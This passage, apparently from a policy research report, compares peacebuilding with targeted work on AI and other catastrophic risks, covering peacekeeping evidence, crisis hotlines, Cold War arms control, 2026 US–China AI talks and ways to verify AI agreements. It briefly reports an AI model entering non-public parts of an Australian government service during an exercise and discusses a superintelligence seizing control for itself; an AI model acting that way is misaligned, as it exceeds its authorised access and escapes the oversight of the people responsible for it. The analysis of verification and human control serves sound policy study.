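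The researcher Brian Tomasik applied similar reasoning to peace. He argued that an altruist in 1800 who bet on one specific issue would almost certainly have chosen the wrong one, but might have correctly guessed that world peace, wisdom and cooperative institutions would matter. If people today know as little about the coming centuries, peace is a safer bet than any single research project.

Ord replies, according to an EA Forum summary, that people today know much more about what threatens them. Most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so there are specific dangers to work on. Ord adds that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. Even someone who thinks broad work is somewhat better in principle should therefore put extra money into targeted work.

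Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that the idea of a risk factor is "dangerous" because almost anything good for society, such as better education, might lower existential risk a little. People trying to reduce that risk could use the idea to justify work they already wanted to do, leaving even fewer people working on neglected dangers.

Cheap solutions to specific problems can do a lot of good, as an example from medicine shows. According to Todd, oral rehydration therapy and similar work have cut annual deaths from diarrhoea by 3 million over the past five decades. Wars and political famines killed an average of 2 million people a year during the twentieth century, so complete world peace would have saved fewer lives. This comparison leaves out wars that could have happened but didn't, and one nuclear war could have reversed it.

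Ord's reply is weaker for AI than for asteroids or pandemics, because the form of the danger keeps changing. When Ord was writing *The Precipice*, the leading systems were agents that learned to win games. By 2024 language models had replaced them, and Ord said the book's main scenario no longer applied directly. Developers have since turned language models into agents, which makes that scenario relevant again. Targeted research based on one kind of AI can therefore become less useful within five years, whereas better relations between the US and China would probably have helped throughout.

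Peace can reduce risk in many ways, so the case for it doesn't depend on being right about any one of them. But each way usually takes many steps. For example, a treaty has to ease tension, that has to slow development, developers have to spend the extra time on safety, and their safety work has to succeed. If each step has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening is one in 16. Having many ways to reduce risk makes up for this only if they don't all depend on the same unlikely step.

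According to *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017), Beckstead later became less sceptical of targeted work. Timing is another reason to favour targeted work. In the examples from 1500 and 1800, broad improvements had centuries to produce benefits. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years has much less reason to support slow improvements in international relations, unless particular diplomatic steps can work in time.

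## What is known to reduce conflict and rebuild trust?

Some kinds of conflict are harder to reduce than others. Researchers have studied dozens of peacekeeping missions in civil wars and found good results. They have much less evidence on how to reduce tension between great powers. They have also run many experiments on trust between citizens, but most found small effects that faded.

### Peacekeeping in civil wars

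UN peacekeepers are soldiers, police and civilians whom member states lend to the UN. They usually work with the host government's consent, monitoring ceasefires, patrolling near camps for displaced people, and sometimes training police or helping to run elections. Statistical studies link peacekeeping with less violence, despite its notorious failures in Rwanda and Bosnia. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed these studies in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and thought the link so well established that scholars should stop asking whether peacekeeping works and study how, when and why.

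Barbara Walter had earlier summarised the findings in the World Bank's *Most people think peacekeeping doesn't work. They're wrong*. Missions do better when they are larger, have stronger mandates or are run by the UN. Walter blames the failures on late arrival, too few soldiers or a lack of permission to use force. That is plausible for Rwanda, but after any mission fails, it is easy to say that it had too little support.

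Lise Howard counts two-thirds of completed UN peacekeeping missions since the Cold War as successes, according to ADF's *Studies U.N. Missions Prove to Be Successful* (2023). Some of those wars would have ended anyway, so the success rate alone doesn't measure what the peacekeepers achieved.

In *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019) used data from 1960 to 2013 to estimate how peacekeeping changes the chance that a conflict starts, escalates, continues or returns. They then simulated 2001 to 2013 with different amounts of peacekeeping. The simulations include benefits that build up over time, since a war that peacekeepers shrink this year is easier to end a few years later. The table uses figures from their summary, *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective* (2018).

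| Policy from 2001 | Major conflicts in 2013 | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| No UN peacekeeping | 9 or 10 | None |
| What the UN actually did | 6 | About $8.5 billion |
| Large missions with strong mandates in most conflicts | 2 or 3 | $17 billion |

Over the 13 years, the most ambitious peacekeeping policy would have cost about $200 billion and saved 150,000 lives compared with no peacekeeping, or roughly $1.3 million for each death avoided. This figure leaves out war's economic damage and the deaths from hunger and disease, which often outnumber deaths in battle.

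The ambitious policy would also have needed the UN Security Council's agreement. The six major conflicts of 2013 were in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iraq, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria. American troops were fighting in Afghanistan, and Russia was arming the Syrian government and vetoing resolutions against it. The simulation shows what strong missions might have done in these countries if the countries resembled those where the UN had sent missions before.

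### Do peacekeepers go to the easy wars?

A simple comparison of wars with and without UN peacekeepers would overstate their effect if the UN sent them mainly to wars that were about to end, and understate it if the UN sent them to the worst wars.

In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, Fortna (2004) looked at which civil wars received peacekeepers. Missions with the parties' consent tended to go to harder cases, especially those where neither side had won. Peace is usually more stable after a clear victory, a long war or a war with fewer deaths, and in richer countries. After adjusting for such differences, Fortna found that peacekeepers improved the chances of a lasting peace. But researchers can adjust only for measured differences, and no dataset would record, for example, that a rebel leader is ready to settle, though diplomats may know it.

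Carnegie and Mikulaschek (2020) found a way around this problem in *The Promise of Peacekeeping*. African states take turns on the Security Council, and the council's presidency rotates monthly in alphabetical order. A state with more power on the council gets more peacekeepers sent to its region. Because alphabetical order is unrelated to how any war is going, the rotation works somewhat like a lottery that gives some wars extra peacekeepers.

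Ratner's *Peacekeeping Work* reports that each 100 extra peacekeepers who arrived because of the presidency prevented an average of 17 civilian casualties a month, compared with 12 for those who arrived because of council membership. The main weakness of the method is that a state chairing the council might also press for sanctions or mediation, and the estimates would then include the effects of those measures as well as the effect of the peacekeepers.

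Peacekeepers reduced casualties caused by rebels but had almost no effect on killings by government forces. Ratner suggests this is because peacekeepers need the government's permission to stay, so they avoid confronting it.

What happens after peacekeepers leave is less clear. *In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng, 2025) compared areas of Africa with and without peacekeepers from 1994 to 2020, using squares about 55 kilometres wide. Conflict became less likely where peacekeepers went, and stayed less likely. Deaths fell at first, but rose again after peacekeepers withdrew. Satellite images of lights at night, a rough measure of economic activity, showed little sign of recovery. Peacekeeping may therefore suppress violence without removing its causes.

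Zeng's finding matters now because the UN is withdrawing peacekeepers for lack of money. According to SIPRI's *Peacekeeping in peril amid plummeting troop numbers and geopolitical deadlock* (2026), 78,633 people were serving in peace operations of all kinds at the end of 2025, 49% fewer than in 2016. The total fell by 17% in 2025. According to UN News (2025), the UN told its missions that October to cut spending by 15%, and they had so little time that this meant losing about a quarter of their staff.

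The shortage has continued into 2026. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *UN Peace Operations Gone Broke* puts the gap at $2.07 billion in a $5.26 billion budget, and attributes it to the two largest contributors, the United States and China, not paying in full and on time. Missions are closing sites where they protect civilians, although the Security Council has not changed their mandates. The UN has since agreed to stop crediting states with "unspent" money that it never received, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. That should ease the cash shortage, but it doesn't force states to pay what they owe.

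Nobody has yet measured how many deaths the cuts have caused, but Sudan shows what could be at stake. A joint UN and African Union mission, headquartered in El Fasher, once ran more than 200 patrols a day in Darfur. The mission closed at the end of 2020, a full civil war later broke out, and the massacres of 2025 took place in El Fasher. Because of the war, the closure alone can't be blamed for the massacres.

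### Hotlines between rival powers

Fortna found in *Interstate Peacekeeping* (2004) that peacekeepers can also help after wars between states, but no mission could separate the armies of the United States and China. Governments have relied on other measures to manage great-power tension. The best known is the crisis hotline.

A hotline is a dedicated channel between leaders or armed forces, meant to let each side explain its actions before the other misreads them. Washington and Moscow set up the first in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It carried text rather than speech, which gave translators time and left a written record. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft heading towards the ship were only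 going to investigate. Without that message, Moscow might have thought the United States was joining the war.

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but it has often failed when the United States most wanted to use it. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained that a hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

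These failures were political rather than technical. Chinese officers usually can't discuss a crisis until the Communist Party's leadership has settled on a position, so an early call may reach someone with no authority to say anything. Beijing also refuses contact to show displeasure. American officials say their Chinese counterparts also object that hotlines are like seat belts for speeding drivers. If a hotline makes close encounters safer, American ships and aircraft may come closer to China's coast.

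Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts, and the commanders responsible for the waters around Taiwan spoke by video in September 2024. The channel for AI talks that the two governments opened in 2026 could also break down, since either side can stop answering.

### Unofficial talks

Diplomats call official negotiations Track I. In Track II, academics, retired officers and former officials meet privately to talk about matters their governments won't or can't discuss. Participants can test an idea without committing anyone to it, then report back to people in power.

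Such talks are cheap and can depend on very few funders. In *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes a $200,000 grant to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, for a dialogue between Americans and Chinese on strategic nuclear issues. It says the dialogue was the only one of its kind and was close to collapse for lack of money.

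Reuters reported in June 2024 that the talks had resumed in Shanghai that March, for the first time in five years. The American participants said they feared China might threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese participants replied that China would win such a war without using them. Each side may have learned something about how the other thinks, but it is hard to say whether this made war less likely. In July China suspended the official talks on arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

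A Cold War case offers better evidence of an effect. American governments had long argued that they could not check whether the Soviet Union was keeping to limits on underground nuclear tests. In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near American and Soviet test sites. By July American scientists were taking readings near the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, traces how Soviet scientists used their contacts with Americans to win Mikhail Gorbachev's support. The project showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitors on its soil, although Gorbachev was already looking for ways to reduce tension and might have allowed them later without the project.

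Supporters of Track II tend to tell stories like this one, while there are few records of meetings that achieved nothing. A fair test would need a list of all such dialogues, including the failures, and some idea of what would have happened without them.

### Why the evidence on great powers is thin

Peacekeeping researchers can compare many civil wars, some with peacekeepers and some without. But there are few great powers, and wars between them are so rare that researchers can learn little from decades of peace about what prevented war.

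Suppose two rivals have a 1% chance of war each year, and a hotline would cut it to 0.5%. The chance of 50 years of peace is about 61% without the hotline and about 78% with it, so 50 peaceful years are only 1.3 times as likely if the hotline works as if it does nothing. Peace would have to last more than 450 years to be ten times as likely if the hotline works.

Hotlines also lack a proper comparison group. Rivals set them up when they already want to avoid war, so they might have stayed at peace without them. Historians can examine how leaders used a hotline in a particular crisis, which is better evidence than counting years of peace, but they can't see how the same crisis would have gone without it. For the same reasons, nobody has tested Clare's guess that conflict is at least ten times harder to reduce than a specific risk.

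### Trust between citizens

Experiments on trust are much easier to run, because researchers can assign people at random to meet, talk or do neither. One old idea is that contact between groups reduces prejudice. In *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) found only 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. Contact usually reduced prejudice, but it reduced ethnic and racial prejudice much less than other kinds of prejudice, and none of the experiments measured its effect on ethnic or racial prejudice in adults over 25.

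*Building Social Cohesion between Christians and Muslims through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) tested whether contact between Christians and Muslims could build trust soon after a war. Christians whom Islamic State had driven from their homes joined football teams that were either all Christian or partly Muslim. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to train with Muslims six months later, but were not clearly more willing to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city. The players came to trust the Muslims they had met, but this trust did not reliably extend to strangers.

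*The Promise and Pitfalls of Cross-Partisan Conversations for Reducing Affective Polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) reports experiments that paired Democrats and Republicans for video calls. Talking about what a perfect day would look like greatly reduced their dislike of the other party's supporters, but the effect faded over the following months. Talking about why they supported their own party had no effect. This is discouraging for AI policy, where people would have to discuss their disagreements.

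Longer and better organised discussion may do more. In 2019 the project America in One Room brought more than 500 randomly selected voters together for a long weekend to read balanced briefings, question experts and talk in small groups with moderators. Their views on the most divisive policies converged more than those of a comparison group who stayed at home. Fishkin and colleagues, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), found that the two groups voted differently about a year later, and attribute this to greater political engagement. But involving even 1% of American adults would take about 5,000 such weekends.

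AI could make group discussions cheaper to run by doing the moderator's work. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the statement predicted to win the most support, the members criticise it, and the language model writes a new version.

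The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that AI can replace a skilled mediator. Agreeing on a statement also doesn't mean that participants trusted the people who helped to write it.

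Later experiments suggest that people may be reluctant to use such systems. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Those who read about a discussion run by AI were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion than those who read about one run by humans. If people who distrust AI stay away, these discussions will leave out many of those whose trust most needs rebuilding.

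AI can also help without anyone having to join a discussion. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) tested this on X during the 2024 American election campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find hostile political posts and move them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. A platform could do this for millions of users, but it might not want to if hostile posts keep people scrolling.

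Few of these effects last. *Why Depolarization Is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 attempts to reduce hostility between American parties. The average attempt improved feelings by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the gain disappeared within two weeks. Giving people several treatments at once, or repeating them, made little difference. The researchers conclude that lasting change would have to come from political leaders and the incentives they face.

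Changing a specific belief may be easier than changing how people feel about a group. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the chatbot responded to their particular arguments. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A similar method might help people judge a warning about AI, but only if they trusted the company that built the chatbot.

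### Wars, rivals and the time available

Peacekeeping has the best evidence, but it addresses civil wars, while the argument about AI depends mostly on relations between the United States and China. Sub-Saharan Africa hosts 70% of the world's peacekeepers, according to SIPRI's *Developments and Trends in Multilateral Peace Operations, 2025*.

Fewer civil wars could still help a little. Under Kempkey and colleagues' event-centred formula, if peacekeeping halved the number of smaller conflicts that could draw in great powers, it would halve the risk from that route. But peacekeepers are least likely to go where great powers support opposite sides, because those powers can veto the mission. The Security Council has not created a new UN-led peacekeeping operation since 2014. When the United States wanted one for Haiti, China and Russia opposed it. Better relations between great powers may have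 to come before more peacekeeping.

Peacekeeping is also slow compared with AI progress. According to Zeng, full deployment usually takes about six months from a Security Council resolution, but some missions take years. In Sierra Leone, a success that Hegre and colleagues describe, the war ended three years after peacekeepers arrived. In the scenario behind Gan's model, AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing scientific experts in 18 months. A mission approved at the start of that period would typically reach full strength with about a year left.

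Hotlines and unofficial talks can work on that timescale if both governments want them. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened about ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and American scientists were recording seismic data in Kazakhstan two months after the agreement that let them in. A binding treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests took longer. It came into force in December 1990, more than four years after the first sensors arrived.

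## Must trust come before agreements on AI?

If advanced AI can't be safe in a hostile world, governments have to make peace before they deploy it. The proposal closest to this view is Carayannis and Draper's Universal Global Peace Treaty (2022). They worry that someone will build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, while states still treat war as normal. A government could then use it to fight for control of the world, or the AI could fight for control for itself.

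States would sign a general treaty to help end existing wars and prevent new ones, and a separate convention on cyberweapons and AI. Carayannis and Draper hope this would influence both governments and the AI itself. Governments would comply partly from self-interest and partly because they would not want to stand apart from other states. A superintelligence might also respect the treaty, particularly if it valued peace.

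A treaty could influence an AI that learned what is acceptable from the rules governments have signed, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would learn that way. Otherwise, an AI that already valued peace would hardly need the treaty, and one that didn't would have no obvious reason to obey it.

Governments have also made this promise before. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, they renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Japan was among the first to sign, and it invaded Manchuria three years later. The UN Charter has banned the use of force since 1945, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, yet Uppsala University counted eight conflicts between states in 2025. In *The Internationalists* (2017), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that the 1928 pact began to make conquest illegitimate, and that states seized far less territory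 after 1945. If they are right, a peace treaty can change how states behave, but this one did so only after about two decades and a world war.

Carayannis and Draper present their treaty as a way to reduce risk, so it could be worth having even if some wars continued. But if agreements on AI require peace first, the treaty could not deliver that peace.

### Why states that want peace still arm

Two governments can want peace and still frighten each other. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this "security dilemma" in 1978. A state that arms only to defend itself makes its neighbour less safe, so the neighbour arms too, and both end up worse off. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A border fort can't move, so it worries a neighbour very little, but a tank can defend a town or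 capture one.

Advanced AI is more like the tank. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and an outsider can't tell which use a new data centre is for. Autonomous weapons create a similar problem. According to *Global, selective, or both?*, the US National Security Commission on AI argued that the United States could not give them up alone, because enemy countries were not doing so.

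Some of this fear may come from misjudging the other side's motives. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), treats trust as a belief that the other side would rather cooperate than exploit cooperation. Friendly words do little to create that belief, because a government planning to cheat would use them too. A costly signal works better, because the sender gives up something that a cheat would want to keep. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, where a government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep them.

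How much trust an agreement needs depends on what a country would lose if the other side cheated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country gains 10 from a limit on AI if its rival complies, loses 20 if the rival secretly cheats, and gains nothing by continuing to race. The country should sign only if it thinks the rival is more than 67% likely to comply. If inspectors could catch cheating early enough to cut the loss from 20 to 2, the country should sign at anything above 17%. Inspections would also make the rival more likely to comply, since it would gain less by cheating. Verification can therefore replace a lot of trust, though not all of it.

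Governments nevertheless rarely agree to arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains this by the risks of inspection. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may help an enemy attack the inspected state. Agreement is possible only if some form of inspection can catch cheating without making that state unsafe. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

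On this theory, better relations would make agreement easier, because a state has less to fear from exposing its secrets to a country that is unlikely to attack. Inspections that exposed fewer secrets would also help, even if relations stayed bad.

### What earlier agreements needed

Four Cold War attempts at arms control differed in how well the two sides got on and how easily each could check on the other.

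| Attempt | Relations at the time | How each side could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Wartime alliance breaking down | An international authority would inspect nuclear sites | No agreement |
| Hotline and Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Recovering from a near nuclear war | Instruments outside the other's territory | Tests moved underground |
| SALT I, 1972 | Supporting opposite sides in Vietnam | Satellites | Launcher limits mostly held |
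| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The same as for SALT I | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |

In the Baruch Plan, the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work. No country could have vetoed its own punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, but the Soviet government wanted it to do so before controls began. This looks like a failure of trust, since each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains it equally well, because inspectors would have entered a very secretive country that was building its own bomb. Stalin might also have refused any terms that left him without a bomb.

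Fear seems to have mattered more than trust in the nuclear agreements of 1963. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war in October 1962, and within ten months their governments had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Negotiators had spent years trying to ban all tests, but could not agree on how often inspectors could enter the Soviet Union to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, so the treaty left out underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could largely detect from outside the other's territory.

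SALT I, which limited nuclear missiles and missile defences, is the strongest counterexample to the view that peace must come first. On 8 May 1972 President Nixon announced the mining of North Vietnam's ports, even though Soviet ships used them and the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam. Eighteen days later he signed SALT I in Moscow. The two sides limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, and promised not to hide them or interfere with each other's satellites. They didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry, which satellites couldn't see, and both then built many more. The omission also suited the United States, which was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

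The same governments had signed the Biological Weapons Convention less than seven weeks before SALT I, when they trusted each other about as much. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to build a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The Soviet Union also broke the missile-defence part of SALT I by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites found it in 1983.

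That comparison suggests that being able to check compliance mattered more than goodwill, although the agreements differed in other ways. The missile limits were generous, so neither side gained much by breaking them. Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose the secrets of its companies and defence laboratories without reliably catching cheats.

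Trust mattered more when an agreement required inspectors on the ground. The 1987 treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, let each side inspect the other's bases. Earlier Soviet leaders had long resisted such visits, but improving relations helped make them acceptable. The visits gave each government better evidence about the other.

States can reach agreements without first making peace or trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union reached limited agreements while they were enemies, mostly on things that each could check from a distance. A few famous treaties don't show how often rivals manage to agree, though, because rivals that never tried left nothing to study.

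### The 2026 talks between the United States and China

An AI error reportedly nearly caused an armed clash between the United States and China in spring 2026. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, relays a CNN story that an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said they were unaware of the incident.

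Huxiu attributes the talks to this near miss because CNN published the story on 18 September and the talks began two days later. The timing is weak evidence, and neither government has linked the talks to the near miss. Experts were already calling for safeguards before CNN's story. On 17 September, AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported that participants in an unofficial dialogue had warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

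On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI held as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

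The two sides managed this without settling their disputes over AI. Huxiu reports that earlier that month American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. The US trade representative said chip export controls were not on the agenda.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, he and Donald Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear what would count as an incident. The leaders also agreed on a memorandum to improve crisis communication between their armed forces, although ABC News, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), reported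 no major breakthrough on their fundamental differences.

The governments describe the dialogue differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it artificial intelligence. Two days later a Chinese spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules on AI at the November summit in Shenzhen.

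Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. She does not class them as arms control because neither includes verification or enforcement, and neither would slow AI development or change which country is ahead. Confidence-building measures need little trust because a country loses little if the other side ignores them.

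Chinese negotiators had apparently hoped to go further in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wrote in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that there had been too little time for specifics in September. It expected the November round to cover what counts as a major risk, which incidents each country must report and how quickly, and what should happen if one of them fails to report.

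Bessent described American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. They were also setting up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, but he warned against "illusions" about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

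On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The meeting was friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement on chips.

Bessent announced the main result on AI in a television interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule against launching a "major military operation" without a human. These are very different promises, because the narrower one would not cover the thousands of smaller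 decisions armies make every day.

China's published account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention such an agreement. It reports only that Xi wanted the countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Both governments had accepted a narrower rule in 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work.

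It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its November round. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but the accounts of their meeting mention no separate session and no agreed definition of an incident. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article, still described the next round as due that month. The presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

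### Would the incident channel work?

People most often mention the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a model for the AI channel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up these centres, which still exchange arms control notices day and night. Al-Sayed (2026) argues in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that AI doesn't fit this model well, because private companies build the most advanced systems. A government knows when it is about to launch a test missile, but it may not know that a company's AI has broken into a foreign network. Some of the year's incidents became known only when the companies reported them.

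The two governments could therefore trust each other completely and still fail to send a warning in time. New York's law will give companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while the experts in the unofficial dialogue worried about decisions made in minutes. For the channel to work, American and Chinese companies would have to alert their own governments very quickly. Each government could require this without the other's agreement.

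The cargo ship incident shows another limit of a channel to China. American officers believed the chatbot's report, so they didn't know there was an AI incident to announce. They could have asked Beijing what was on the ship, but they would probably have doubted a denial. A second analyst prevented the boarding by checking the evidence, so better checks inside the American military would have been more useful than a channel.

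A channel would help more when one government already knows that something has gone wrong. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If a model did the same to a Chinese military network, a quick American warning might stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. But Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. Technical records from the model's developer would make the explanation more convincing, if the developer were willing to share them.

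### Could verification replace trust?

If the two countries wanted to limit AI development, they would need to check much more than they do now. What they could check would depend on the rule they chose.

| Rule | What outsiders could check now | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of data centres | Buildings and power supplies, from satellite images | Small or disguised sites |
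| Limit the computing power used to train a model | Very little without access to the chips | Training split between several sites |
| Test models before release | Test results that companies publish | Models that companies use only internally |
| Require a human decision before a major strike | Almost nothing | Whether the person had time to think |

The military understanding from Shenzhen is the hardest of these to verify. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not to check whether an officer approved a strike or how carefully the officer considered it.

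Training is more promising, because the largest models need thousands of specialised chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect them in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would check whether the snapshots on a random sample of chips matched the record. If a secret project used 1% of a country's chips and left snapshots on all of them, inspectors who examined 300 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the project's chips.

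That works only if inspectors know where all the chips are. The United States can track its own exports to some extent, but it knows less about chips made in China. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the American chips still available to them because they were trying to build their own supply, though he thought they were many years behind. American export controls may slow China for now, but they also give it another reason to make its own chips, which foreigners will find harder to count.

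*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI work, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers. Overlapping checks would make cheating harder because a country would have to defeat all of them. The researchers think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but the technical methods need more development.

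A full halt would need much stricter controls than a limit on the largest projects. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would require monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cover many universities and ordinary companies. Researchers developing better training methods on paper or with a few chips would also be hard to detect, and those methods could later make a smaller cluster dangerous.

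Coe and Vaynman's problem may be worse for AI than for missiles. An inspector can't take a missile, but someone with access to a data centre might be able to copy a model. The same data centre may also serve a hospital, a bank and an intelligence agency, so a government would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors see what its computers were doing. Without methods that confirm compliance and reveal nothing else, the United States and China would need far more trust than they have today to accept inspections.

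Verification could probably support a narrow agreement on very large data centres now, because each country can look for them with satellites and check the images against chip sales and electricity use. It could not yet support a secure limit on training, let alone a halt to research. To limit training soon, the two countries would have to accept a serious risk of cheating or become much more open with each other.

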